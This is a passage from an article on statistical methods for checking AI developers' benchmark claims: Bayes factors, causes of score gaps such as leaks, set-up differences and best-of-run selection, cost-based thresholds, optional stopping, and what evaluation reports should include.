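A leak is also a weak explanation, although one was possible. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see the solutions to all 300 problems it commissioned except a held-out set of 50. But OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's own test, so a model that had learned those solutions should have done well there too.

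The remaining explanations are differences in the model and in computing power, and the evidence for both is good. OpenAI had said that its headline score of 25% came from settings that used a great deal of computing power. Gülen adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. The 25% could therefore have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested but misleading about the one people could use.

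### DeepSeek V4's scores and its ranking

In the opposite case, the individual scores agree but the conclusions differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, gives V4 Pro 90.1% on GPQA Diamond. CAISI measured 90.4% with a standard error of 2.1 points, which gives a Bayes factor of about 2.5 in favour of the claim.

Yet CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind its rivals, while DeepSeek's results suggested two. DeepSeek itself estimates a lag of three to six months on reasoning.

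The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's report compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 benchmarks scored from 0 to 100. V4 Pro is behind on 12 of them but ahead by 1 point on average. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it is behind by 5 points on average:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | In DeepSeek's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | yes |
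| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | yes |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | no |
| Three mathematics tests | 96 to 97 | 92 to 95 | no |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | no |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44 | 60 | no |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | no |

*Percentages measured by CAISI.*

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the seven tests missing from DeepSeek's report, so DeepSeek didn't leave out only its bad results. CAISI's verdict depends heavily on the last three rows, which have about half the weight because CAISI weights its five subject areas equally. Weighting the areas equally in a simple average widens the gap from 5 points to nearly 8. A different set of benchmarks, chosen in advance just as honestly, could give a different lag.

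One of DeepSeek's scores for V4 Pro looks doubtful. DeepSeek reports 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified and CAISI measured 73.6 ± 2.8%, which counts against the claim by about 5 to 1 under the 5-point alternative. CAISI says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, agent software and token budget. As a rough check, DeepSeek's report lists Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and CAISI measured 79%, which is about 2 points lower, compared with 7 for V4 Pro. The 5-point difference between these gaps is only about one and a half standard errors, so CAISI's set-up might have lowered V4 Pro's score more, or the difference might be due to chance.

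### Tests that reached a different model

A tester can also receive answers from a different model than the one under test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that screened every prompt for sensitive topics such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The system either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The second scoring method moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

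If both scores come from the same answers, the 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions and got at least 89% of those right. But that 89% isn't comparable with other models' scores, because the safeguards were more likely to remove biology questions than physics questions.

Both of Vals AI's scores are correct. The lower one describes what a user would get without the fallback, and the higher one describes a pair of models. If Anthropic had claimed 93%, a Bayes factor would have either supported the claim or overwhelmingly rejected it, depending on which score was used. Anthropic's own apps recorded a switch between models only as a separate log entry, so a tester who saved just the answers couldn't tell which model had written them.

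### Scores that changed during the Astra launch

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and changed some of the scores in its announcement over the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, the agent software and the run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates.

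Some changes that look large involve very few problems. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version of that test has 43 problems, two of them public. The three scores match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the other 41. The common-rate test gives a Bayes factor of 2.5 in favour of the runs with 36 and 32 correct answers sharing one success rate, so random variation between runs could explain even the largest change.

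Noise is less likely to explain the changes to the hallucination rates. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The two rates fell together and returned to exactly their old values, which suggests that OpenAI switched between two versions of the evaluation. The system card omits the number of test items, as two Stanford researchers told Forlini, so a tester can't calculate how surprising the changes are. A fall from 4.2% to 2% would be about two standard errors with 500 items and more than six with 5,000.

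OpenAI listed a score of 99.99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation measured 99.9% when it gave the model a powerful set of tools and 63% with its standard ones. Because the foundation ran the same model both ways, the 37-point difference clearly came from the tools.

### What each cause predicts

These cases suggest five causes to consider when an outsider's score is lower than a developer's:

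| Cause | Same questions, developer's set-up | New, equally hard questions | Raw answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different set-up | gap closes | score stays high with the developer's set-up | cut-off answers, refusals or missing tools in the tester's run |
| Leaked questions | score stays high | score falls | correct answers without working, or copies of mistakes in the answer key |
| Best result chosen from many | average falls slightly below the claim | same small fall | developer's logs contain lower, unpublished runs |
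| Biased reporting | score stays low | score stays low | regrading the developer's answers lowers its score |
| Faulty independent test | gap closes after the tester fixes the fault | depends on the fault | correct answers marked wrong, or errors counted as failures |

"Biased reporting" here means that the published number is higher than the developer's own answers justify, for example because of lenient marking or omitted questions.

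Repeating the test on the same questions with the developer's set-up is usually the best first step, because it distinguishes a difference in set-up from biased reporting as the cause. It can't detect leaked answers, though, because they raise both the developer's score and the repeated one. Reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score therefore ruled out configuration errors but could not show whether V4 Pro had been trained on the questions.

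New questions can reveal a leak only if they are as hard as the old ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. The difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the data fit no leak about as well as a leak that raised the score by 20 points. But on the hardest problems, the model solved 25% of the accessible ones and 55% of the held-out ones.

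A leak can't explain that reversal. The held-out problems may be easier, since Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 accessible problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. A better test would be to give both sets to models from companies that never had the solutions. If those models also do better on the held-out problems, the difference comes from the problems.

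Raw answers are the easiest evidence to get and often the most useful. Epoch AI once had to mark 21 of 290 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro as wrong because the service kept returning errors. The model was solving about 10% of the problems, so the errors probably lowered its score by less than a point. The same error rate would lower the score of a model that solves 90% of the problems by about 6.5 points, which could make the developer's claim look inflated.

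### The best of several runs

The inflation from publishing the best of several honest runs is easy to predict. If $k$ independent runs scatter around a true score $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

$$\operatorname{E}[\max]=\theta+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the probability below $x$. The integral is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. The table assumes the same run noise per question as the earlier example model, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 198 questions.

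| Runs to choose from | 41 questions | 198 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The inflation is larger on small benchmarks, which helps distinguish this cause from biased reporting. For example, an overly lenient grader might add 3 points to a developer's score on a test of any size.

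OpenAI's Astra announcement states that its scores are the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. Choosing the best level adds no inflation if it is clearly better than the others, but if two levels are equally good, publishing the higher score inflates the result as much as publishing the better of two runs would.

Luck of this kind can't explain o3's score. If its true success rate were 10%, it would answer 45 or more of 180 problems correctly in only about one of every 160 million runs.

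Choosing the best answer to each problem raises a score far more than choosing the best run. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch AI's tests. The best of 20 complete runs should reach about 21% at most. But Epoch AI found that o4-mini solved 33% of the problems at least once in 20 runs.

A single claim can never be strong evidence that a developer chose its best run. If the tester knows the true score precisely and the claim is $z$ standard deviations above it, the Bayes factor for "best of $k$" over "one run" is

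$$B=k\,\Phi(z)^{k-1},$$

which can't exceed $k$. With five runs and $\sigma=1.5$, a claim 2 points too high favours selection by 3.4 to 1, and a claim that is exactly right counts against it by 3.2 to 1. The evidence builds up over many claims. If a developer always publishes the best of five, each independent claim multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on average, so six claims would typically be enough to pass 100 to 1.

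Selective reporting of benchmarks is harder to detect, because every published score may be reproducible. Suppose a model is level with its rival on average, but its lead on individual benchmarks is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the developer reports only the better half of the results, the model will appear to lead by an average of $8\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 6.4 points.

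Developers have plenty of room to choose which benchmarks they highlight. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 2025, and found that 63% of them were used by only one developer. Some of those choices are innocent, as when a company builds a test for a new ability. A tester who only repeats the published benchmarks can't tell which choices are innocent, and this is the strongest argument for choosing a set in advance, as CAISI did.

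### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose a developer claims its model scores 85% on a public benchmark. A tester writes 200 new questions in the same style, runs the model on them with a different prompt, and gets 75%.

The tester considers three causes. The new prompt may have lowered the score, the model may have seen the public questions in training, or the new questions may be harder. All three predict 75% on the new questions, so that result can't separate them. The tester gives them prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

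First, the tester runs the public questions with the new prompt. If the prompt caused the disagreement, the score should again be near 75%. Under the other two hypotheses, it should be near 85%. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured score is 83%.

Next, the tester gives both sets of questions to another company's model, which is known not to have seen either. Its score should drop by about 10 points on the new questions if they are harder and by about 0 if they are not, with a standard deviation of 4 points in both cases. The measured drop is 2 points.

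| | Different prompt | Leaked questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Predicted score on public questions | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Probability after measuring 83% | 3% | 58% | 39% |
| Predicted drop for the other model | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Probability after a drop of 2 points | 5% | 86% | 9% |

To update the probabilities, the tester multiplies each one by the height of its predicted bell curve at the measured value, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. After the first measurement, the weights before rescaling are $0.5\times0.029$, $0.3\times0.80$ and $0.2\times0.80$.

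The 86% probability of a leak assumes that one of the three hypotheses is true, so publishing an accusation based on it alone would be careless.

### When every listed cause is wrong

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, even if they all fit the data badly. If the score on the public questions had been 65% instead of 83%, the data would have favoured the prompt over a leak by about 17 million to 1. Yet 65% is more than three standard deviations below what the prompt hypothesis predicts, and if that hypothesis were true, a score that low would occur about once in 2,300 tests.

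As a precaution, the tester can add a vague fourth hypothesis, "something else", with a prior probability of 5%, under which every score from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After a score of 65%, its probability would rise to 67%. After the actual 83%, it would fall to about 1%, so including it has little effect when the list is adequate. The 67% depends on the chosen prior, but such a rise would still give the tester a reason to keep looking.

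A catch-all can't help if a wrong hypothesis predicts the scores well. The tester then needs a predictive check, which tests one hypothesis against a feature of the data that the comparison didn't use. If $T$ is that feature, the check calculates

$$P\big(T(D_{\text{new}})\ge T(D)\mid H\big),$$

the probability that new data generated under hypothesis $H$ would be at least as extreme as the real data. A very small value means that $H$ is missing something, even if it beat every rival. The null test in radio astronomy had a similar purpose, since it exposed a model that had won the ordinary comparison.

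In the invented example, suppose the tester reads the raw answers. About 1% of the answers to the public questions were empty, so all three hypotheses predict about 2 empty answers among the 200 new questions. The tester finds 24, which has a probability far below one in a trillion under any of the three.

The new questions turn out to need longer answers, and the tester's length limit cut off 24 of the model's answers. When the tester raises the limit, the model gets 20 of those 24 right, and its score rises from 150 correct answers to 170, or 85%. The other company's model gives shorter answers and never reached the limit, so its score hardly changed. A difference in set-up did cause the disagreement, but the tester had only considered one that would affect both sets of questions equally.

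Predictive checks can produce false alarms. Someone who examines 20 unrelated features at the 5% level should expect one, so a mildly unusual result is a reason to investigate rather than a finding. The check also doesn't identify the cause of a disagreement.

Raw answers can reveal errors in a benchmark, as one of FrontierMath's public problems shows. Several models answered 281718171540, which did not match the answer key. If the models had merely made mistakes, they would almost certainly not have agreed on a twelve-digit number. In January 2026, Epoch AI found an error in the problem's wording and confirmed that the models had correctly solved the problem as written.

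A later audit found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the corrections, models generally scored higher but their ranking stayed similar.

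## Setting a threshold and reporting the result

Once a tester has ruled out faults such as cut-off answers, someone has to act on the result, such as a regulator deciding whether to accept a developer's safety claim. A result of "7 to 1 in favour" isn't enough to make that decision, which also depends on how bad it would be to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

### A threshold from costs

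Let $C_A$ be the cost of accepting a false claim and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting a true one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. After seeing data $D$, the expected cost of accepting is $P(H_1\mid D)\,C_A$ and the expected cost of rejecting is $P(H_0\mid D)\,C_R$. Accepting is cheaper when the posterior odds on the claim exceed $C_A/C_R$. Since the posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds, the rule is to accept when

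$$B>\frac{C_A}{C_R}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}.$$

With equal costs and even prior odds, the threshold is 1, the cut-off that Ling and Mahadevan used for their switches.

If accepting a false safety claim is 20 times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold for the Bayes factor is 20 at even prior odds. A regulator who already gives the claim an 80% chance needs a Bayes factor of only 5, and one who gives it a 20% chance needs 80. In every case, the claim's posterior probability must be at least 20/21, or about 95%.

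If a developer claims that its model fails at most 1% of the time, a regulator might start with even prior odds and assume that the true rate is between 1% and 5% if the claim is wrong. A test of 100 trials without a failure then gives a Bayes factor of 7.1 in favor of the claim. With a threshold of 20, the regulator should reject the claim or ask for more trials. Reaching the threshold would take 178 trials without a failure.

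Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule with the ratio inverted. In the example, a missed danger is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the test has to distinguish a given failure rate from half that rate. This takes 915 trials without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Even if a missed danger were only 20 times as bad, the 1% case would take 595 trials instead of 178, because a 1% rate is much harder to tell from 0.5% than from 5%.

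People who require a Bayes factor of 10 at even prior odds are acting as if a false acceptance were ten times as bad as a false rejection, even if they never compare the two errors explicitly. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* argues that no threshold is right for every analysis, and that researchers who can't specify how bad each error would be should often report the Bayes factor and leave the decision to others. This suits AI claims well, because a late release mostly hurts the developer, while a dangerous failure may harm somebody else. The developer and those at risk can agree that the evidence is 7 to 1 and still make different decisions.

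### Checking the threshold by simulation

A threshold shows what to do with a result, but not whether the planned test is likely to produce a useful one. Stefan, Gronau and colleagues (2019), in *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior*, describe how to find out before collecting any data. For the 1% claim, the steps are:

1. Draw a failure rate between 0 and 1%, simulate the planned number of trials, and calculate the Bayes factor.
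2. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the Bayes factor falls short of 20, so that the tester would reject a true claim.
3. Do the same with failure rates between 1% and 5%, and count how often the Bayes factor reaches 20, so that the tester would accept a false claim.

For a simple pass-or-fail test, a short calculation gives the exact proportions that the simulation would approach.

| Planned trials | Most failures that still give a Bayes factor of 20 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Average cost |
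|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no result is good enough | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 178 | 0 | 47% | 2.3% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 2 | 57% | 0.8% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 68% | 0.6% | 0.22 |

*The average cost assumes even prior odds and counts one wrongly rejected true claim as 1.*

A regulator who rejected every claim without testing would also have an average loss of 0.50, so the test with 178 trials is almost useless, even though it can reach the threshold. It rejects more than half of the true claims, and a clean result barely justifies accepting the claim.

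The chance of an error also depends on the true failure rate. In the test with 500 trials, a model that fails 0.2% of the time passes in 92% of tests. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time passes in only 12%, even though its developer's claim is true. About 98% of the wrongly accepted models fail less than 2% of the time. If a failure rate of 1.1% does much less harm than one of 5%, treating every false acceptance as equally harmful makes this test look worse than it is.

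The same Bayes factor threshold can produce very different rates of false positives and false negatives. In a simulated medical trial in *Informed Bayesian survival analysis*, a threshold of 10 led to false findings of a treatment effect in 0.3% of cases and of no effect in 3.7%.

Simulation can also reveal mistakes in the calculation. Software has to approximate the Bayes factor for a complicated hierarchical model, and *Workflow Techniques* warns that the approximation can be stable from run to run and still be wrong. If half the simulated data sets are generated by assuming the claim is true, the posterior probability of the claim should average 50% over all of them. Any other average points to an error, although an average of 50% doesn't prove that every result is right.

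### Stopping when the answer is clear

A tester could look at the results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. With ordinary p-values, this makes the tester more likely to reject a true claim. A tester who checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will reject a true claim about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

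A Bayes factor depends on the data and the two hypotheses, but not on why the tester stopped collecting data. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter can't mislead anyone by stopping at a convenient moment without saying so. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) explains that if an exact claim is true, the chance that the evidence against it ever reaches 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks the result.

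A tester who checks the 1% claim after every trial can stop early and accept it after 178 trials with no failures, 322 with one, or 454 with two. If they give up after the 454th trial, they will have accepted 68% of true claims and 3.4% of false ones. With even prior odds, one accepted claim in 21 is false, which matches posterior odds of 20 to 1. Statisticians call this match calibration. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated it in 2014 with 40,000 simulated experiments, each stopping when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations.

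But this tester's average loss is 0.50, the same as for rejecting everything, because the tester stops at posterior odds of 20 to 1, where accepting and rejecting have equal expected losses. The threshold calculated from the losses is for deciding once the data are in. While further trials are easy to run, the tester should continue until the evidence is well past that threshold. A Bayes factor of 100, for example, would take 324 clean trials.

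De Heide and Grünwald mainly object that calibration holds only on average over the prior. Suppose every false claim came from a model with a failure rate of 1.2%, instead of from models with rates spread evenly from 1% to 5%. The tester who checks after every trial would then accept 19% of false claims, and about one accepted claim in five would be false. When de Heide and Grünwald repeated Rouder's kind of simulation with a fixed effect instead of one drawn from the prior, the posterior odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and much further off with early stopping. A tester who truly believes the prior can ignore this problem, but hardly anyone truly believes a default prior.

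Some default priors also change with the sampling plan. The Jeffreys prior for a failure rate is a proper probability distribution when the number of trials is fixed. If the tester instead plans to stop after a set number of failures, the same rule gives a different prior, which doesn't add up to 1. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) likewise makes calibration conditional on priors that don't depend on when the tester stops.

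Early stopping distorts simple estimates too. If a model fails 1% of the time and the tester stops at the first failure, the observed failure rate will average 4.7% over many such tests. A developer who discards a bad run and starts again creates a separate problem, which no Bayes factor calculated from the remaining runs can correct.

### Stopping rules for language-model tests

The UK AI Security Institute has published a tool that stops running trials once an estimate is precise enough, regardless of whether the estimate supports a claim. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested the tool in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. Pilditch ran all the trials, then compared the full score with the score at the point where the tool would have stopped. Stopping early would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the two scores differed by 0.6 points on average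 and 2.2 at most.

Those comparisons show that the shorter test agrees with the longer one, but they don't show that either is accurate. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to limited data rather than a badly chosen model.

This rule also stops testing too early for some decisions. By default, it stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.15 points. Against the 5-point bell-curve alternative used for GPT-5, even a perfect match would give a Bayes factor of only about 4.5. A tester who needs a Bayes factor of 20 would have to require a narrower interval.

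Pilditch adds a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated score is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop. The safeguard doesn't apply near 100%, so a safety tester has to record failures as 1 and safe replies as 0. With the opposite coding, a model that fails 0.5% of the time would score 99.5%, and the tool wouldn't widen the interval.

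Other researchers have developed intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks the results. *CELEUS* (2026) keeps a running total of the evidence against every possible score and drops a score when its total reaches 20. If a score is correct, its total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A Bayes factor against an exact claim has the same property, so the two approaches are closely related. *CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer samples than earlier methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs similar intervals and uses older models' results to choose the next question. On some of the paper's synthetic data sets, choosing questions at random worked better.

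### When an interval is enough

A tester can often report the difference between two scores with a 95% interval instead of a Bayes factor, which would require an alternative hypothesis. OpenAI's claim for GPT-5 was 1.2 points above Epoch AI's measurement, with an interval from −3.1 to 5.5. The scores are close enough for a reader who cares only about differences of 10 points, but the data don't settle the matter for a reader with a tolerance of 3 points. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the interval runs from 4.1 to 15.9 points, so the claim fails at a tolerance of 3.

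For rare failures, an upper limit serves the same purpose. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

The interval also contains information that the Bayes factor leaves out. GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points with a standard error of 2.2 gives a Bayes factor of 2.2, but so does a gap of 1.3 points with a standard error of 1, even though the second measurement is more than twice as precise. If the errors follow a bell curve, a reader can calculate a Bayes factor from the gap and its standard error, but can't recover them from the Bayes factor. A report should always give the estimated difference, even if its main result is a Bayes factor.

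A Bayes factor is more useful when someone wants to know how strongly the data support agreement. GPT-5's Bayes factor for agreement within 3 points is 5.4. At even prior odds, that is enough to accept agreement if wrongly accepting it is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, but not if wrongly accepting it is 20 times as bad.

Intervals also can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same gap, such as a different prompt and leaked questions. The tester can compare these explanations by running further tests for which they predict different results, then computing a Bayes factor.

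A Bayes factor is convenient when results arrive in batches because the tester can update it after each one, although this advantage is smaller now that intervals like those from *CELEUS* also allow repeated checking. The tester can also use it to combine different kinds of evidence, such as scores and counts of empty answers.

### What to report

Developers often leave out the numbers a reader needs. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts are risky, but can't estimate the share of responses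 that are harmful.

To redo a test with a different prior and tolerance, a reader needs:

- the exact claim, the model version and both test set-ups;
- the result for every question and run, or at least the number of failures and trials in the same unit, with any grouping of related questions;
- the estimated difference, its standard error and the sources of noise it includes;
- the alternative hypothesis and the tolerance, with the reason for each and the date when the tester chose them;
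- the Bayes factor for that choice and for a range of others;
- the costs and prior odds behind any decision, and the simulated error rates;
- the rule for stopping, and every run that the tester started, including abandoned ones;
- for a safety test, how often it detects the problem in a model known to have it, and how often it raises a false alarm on a model known to be safe.
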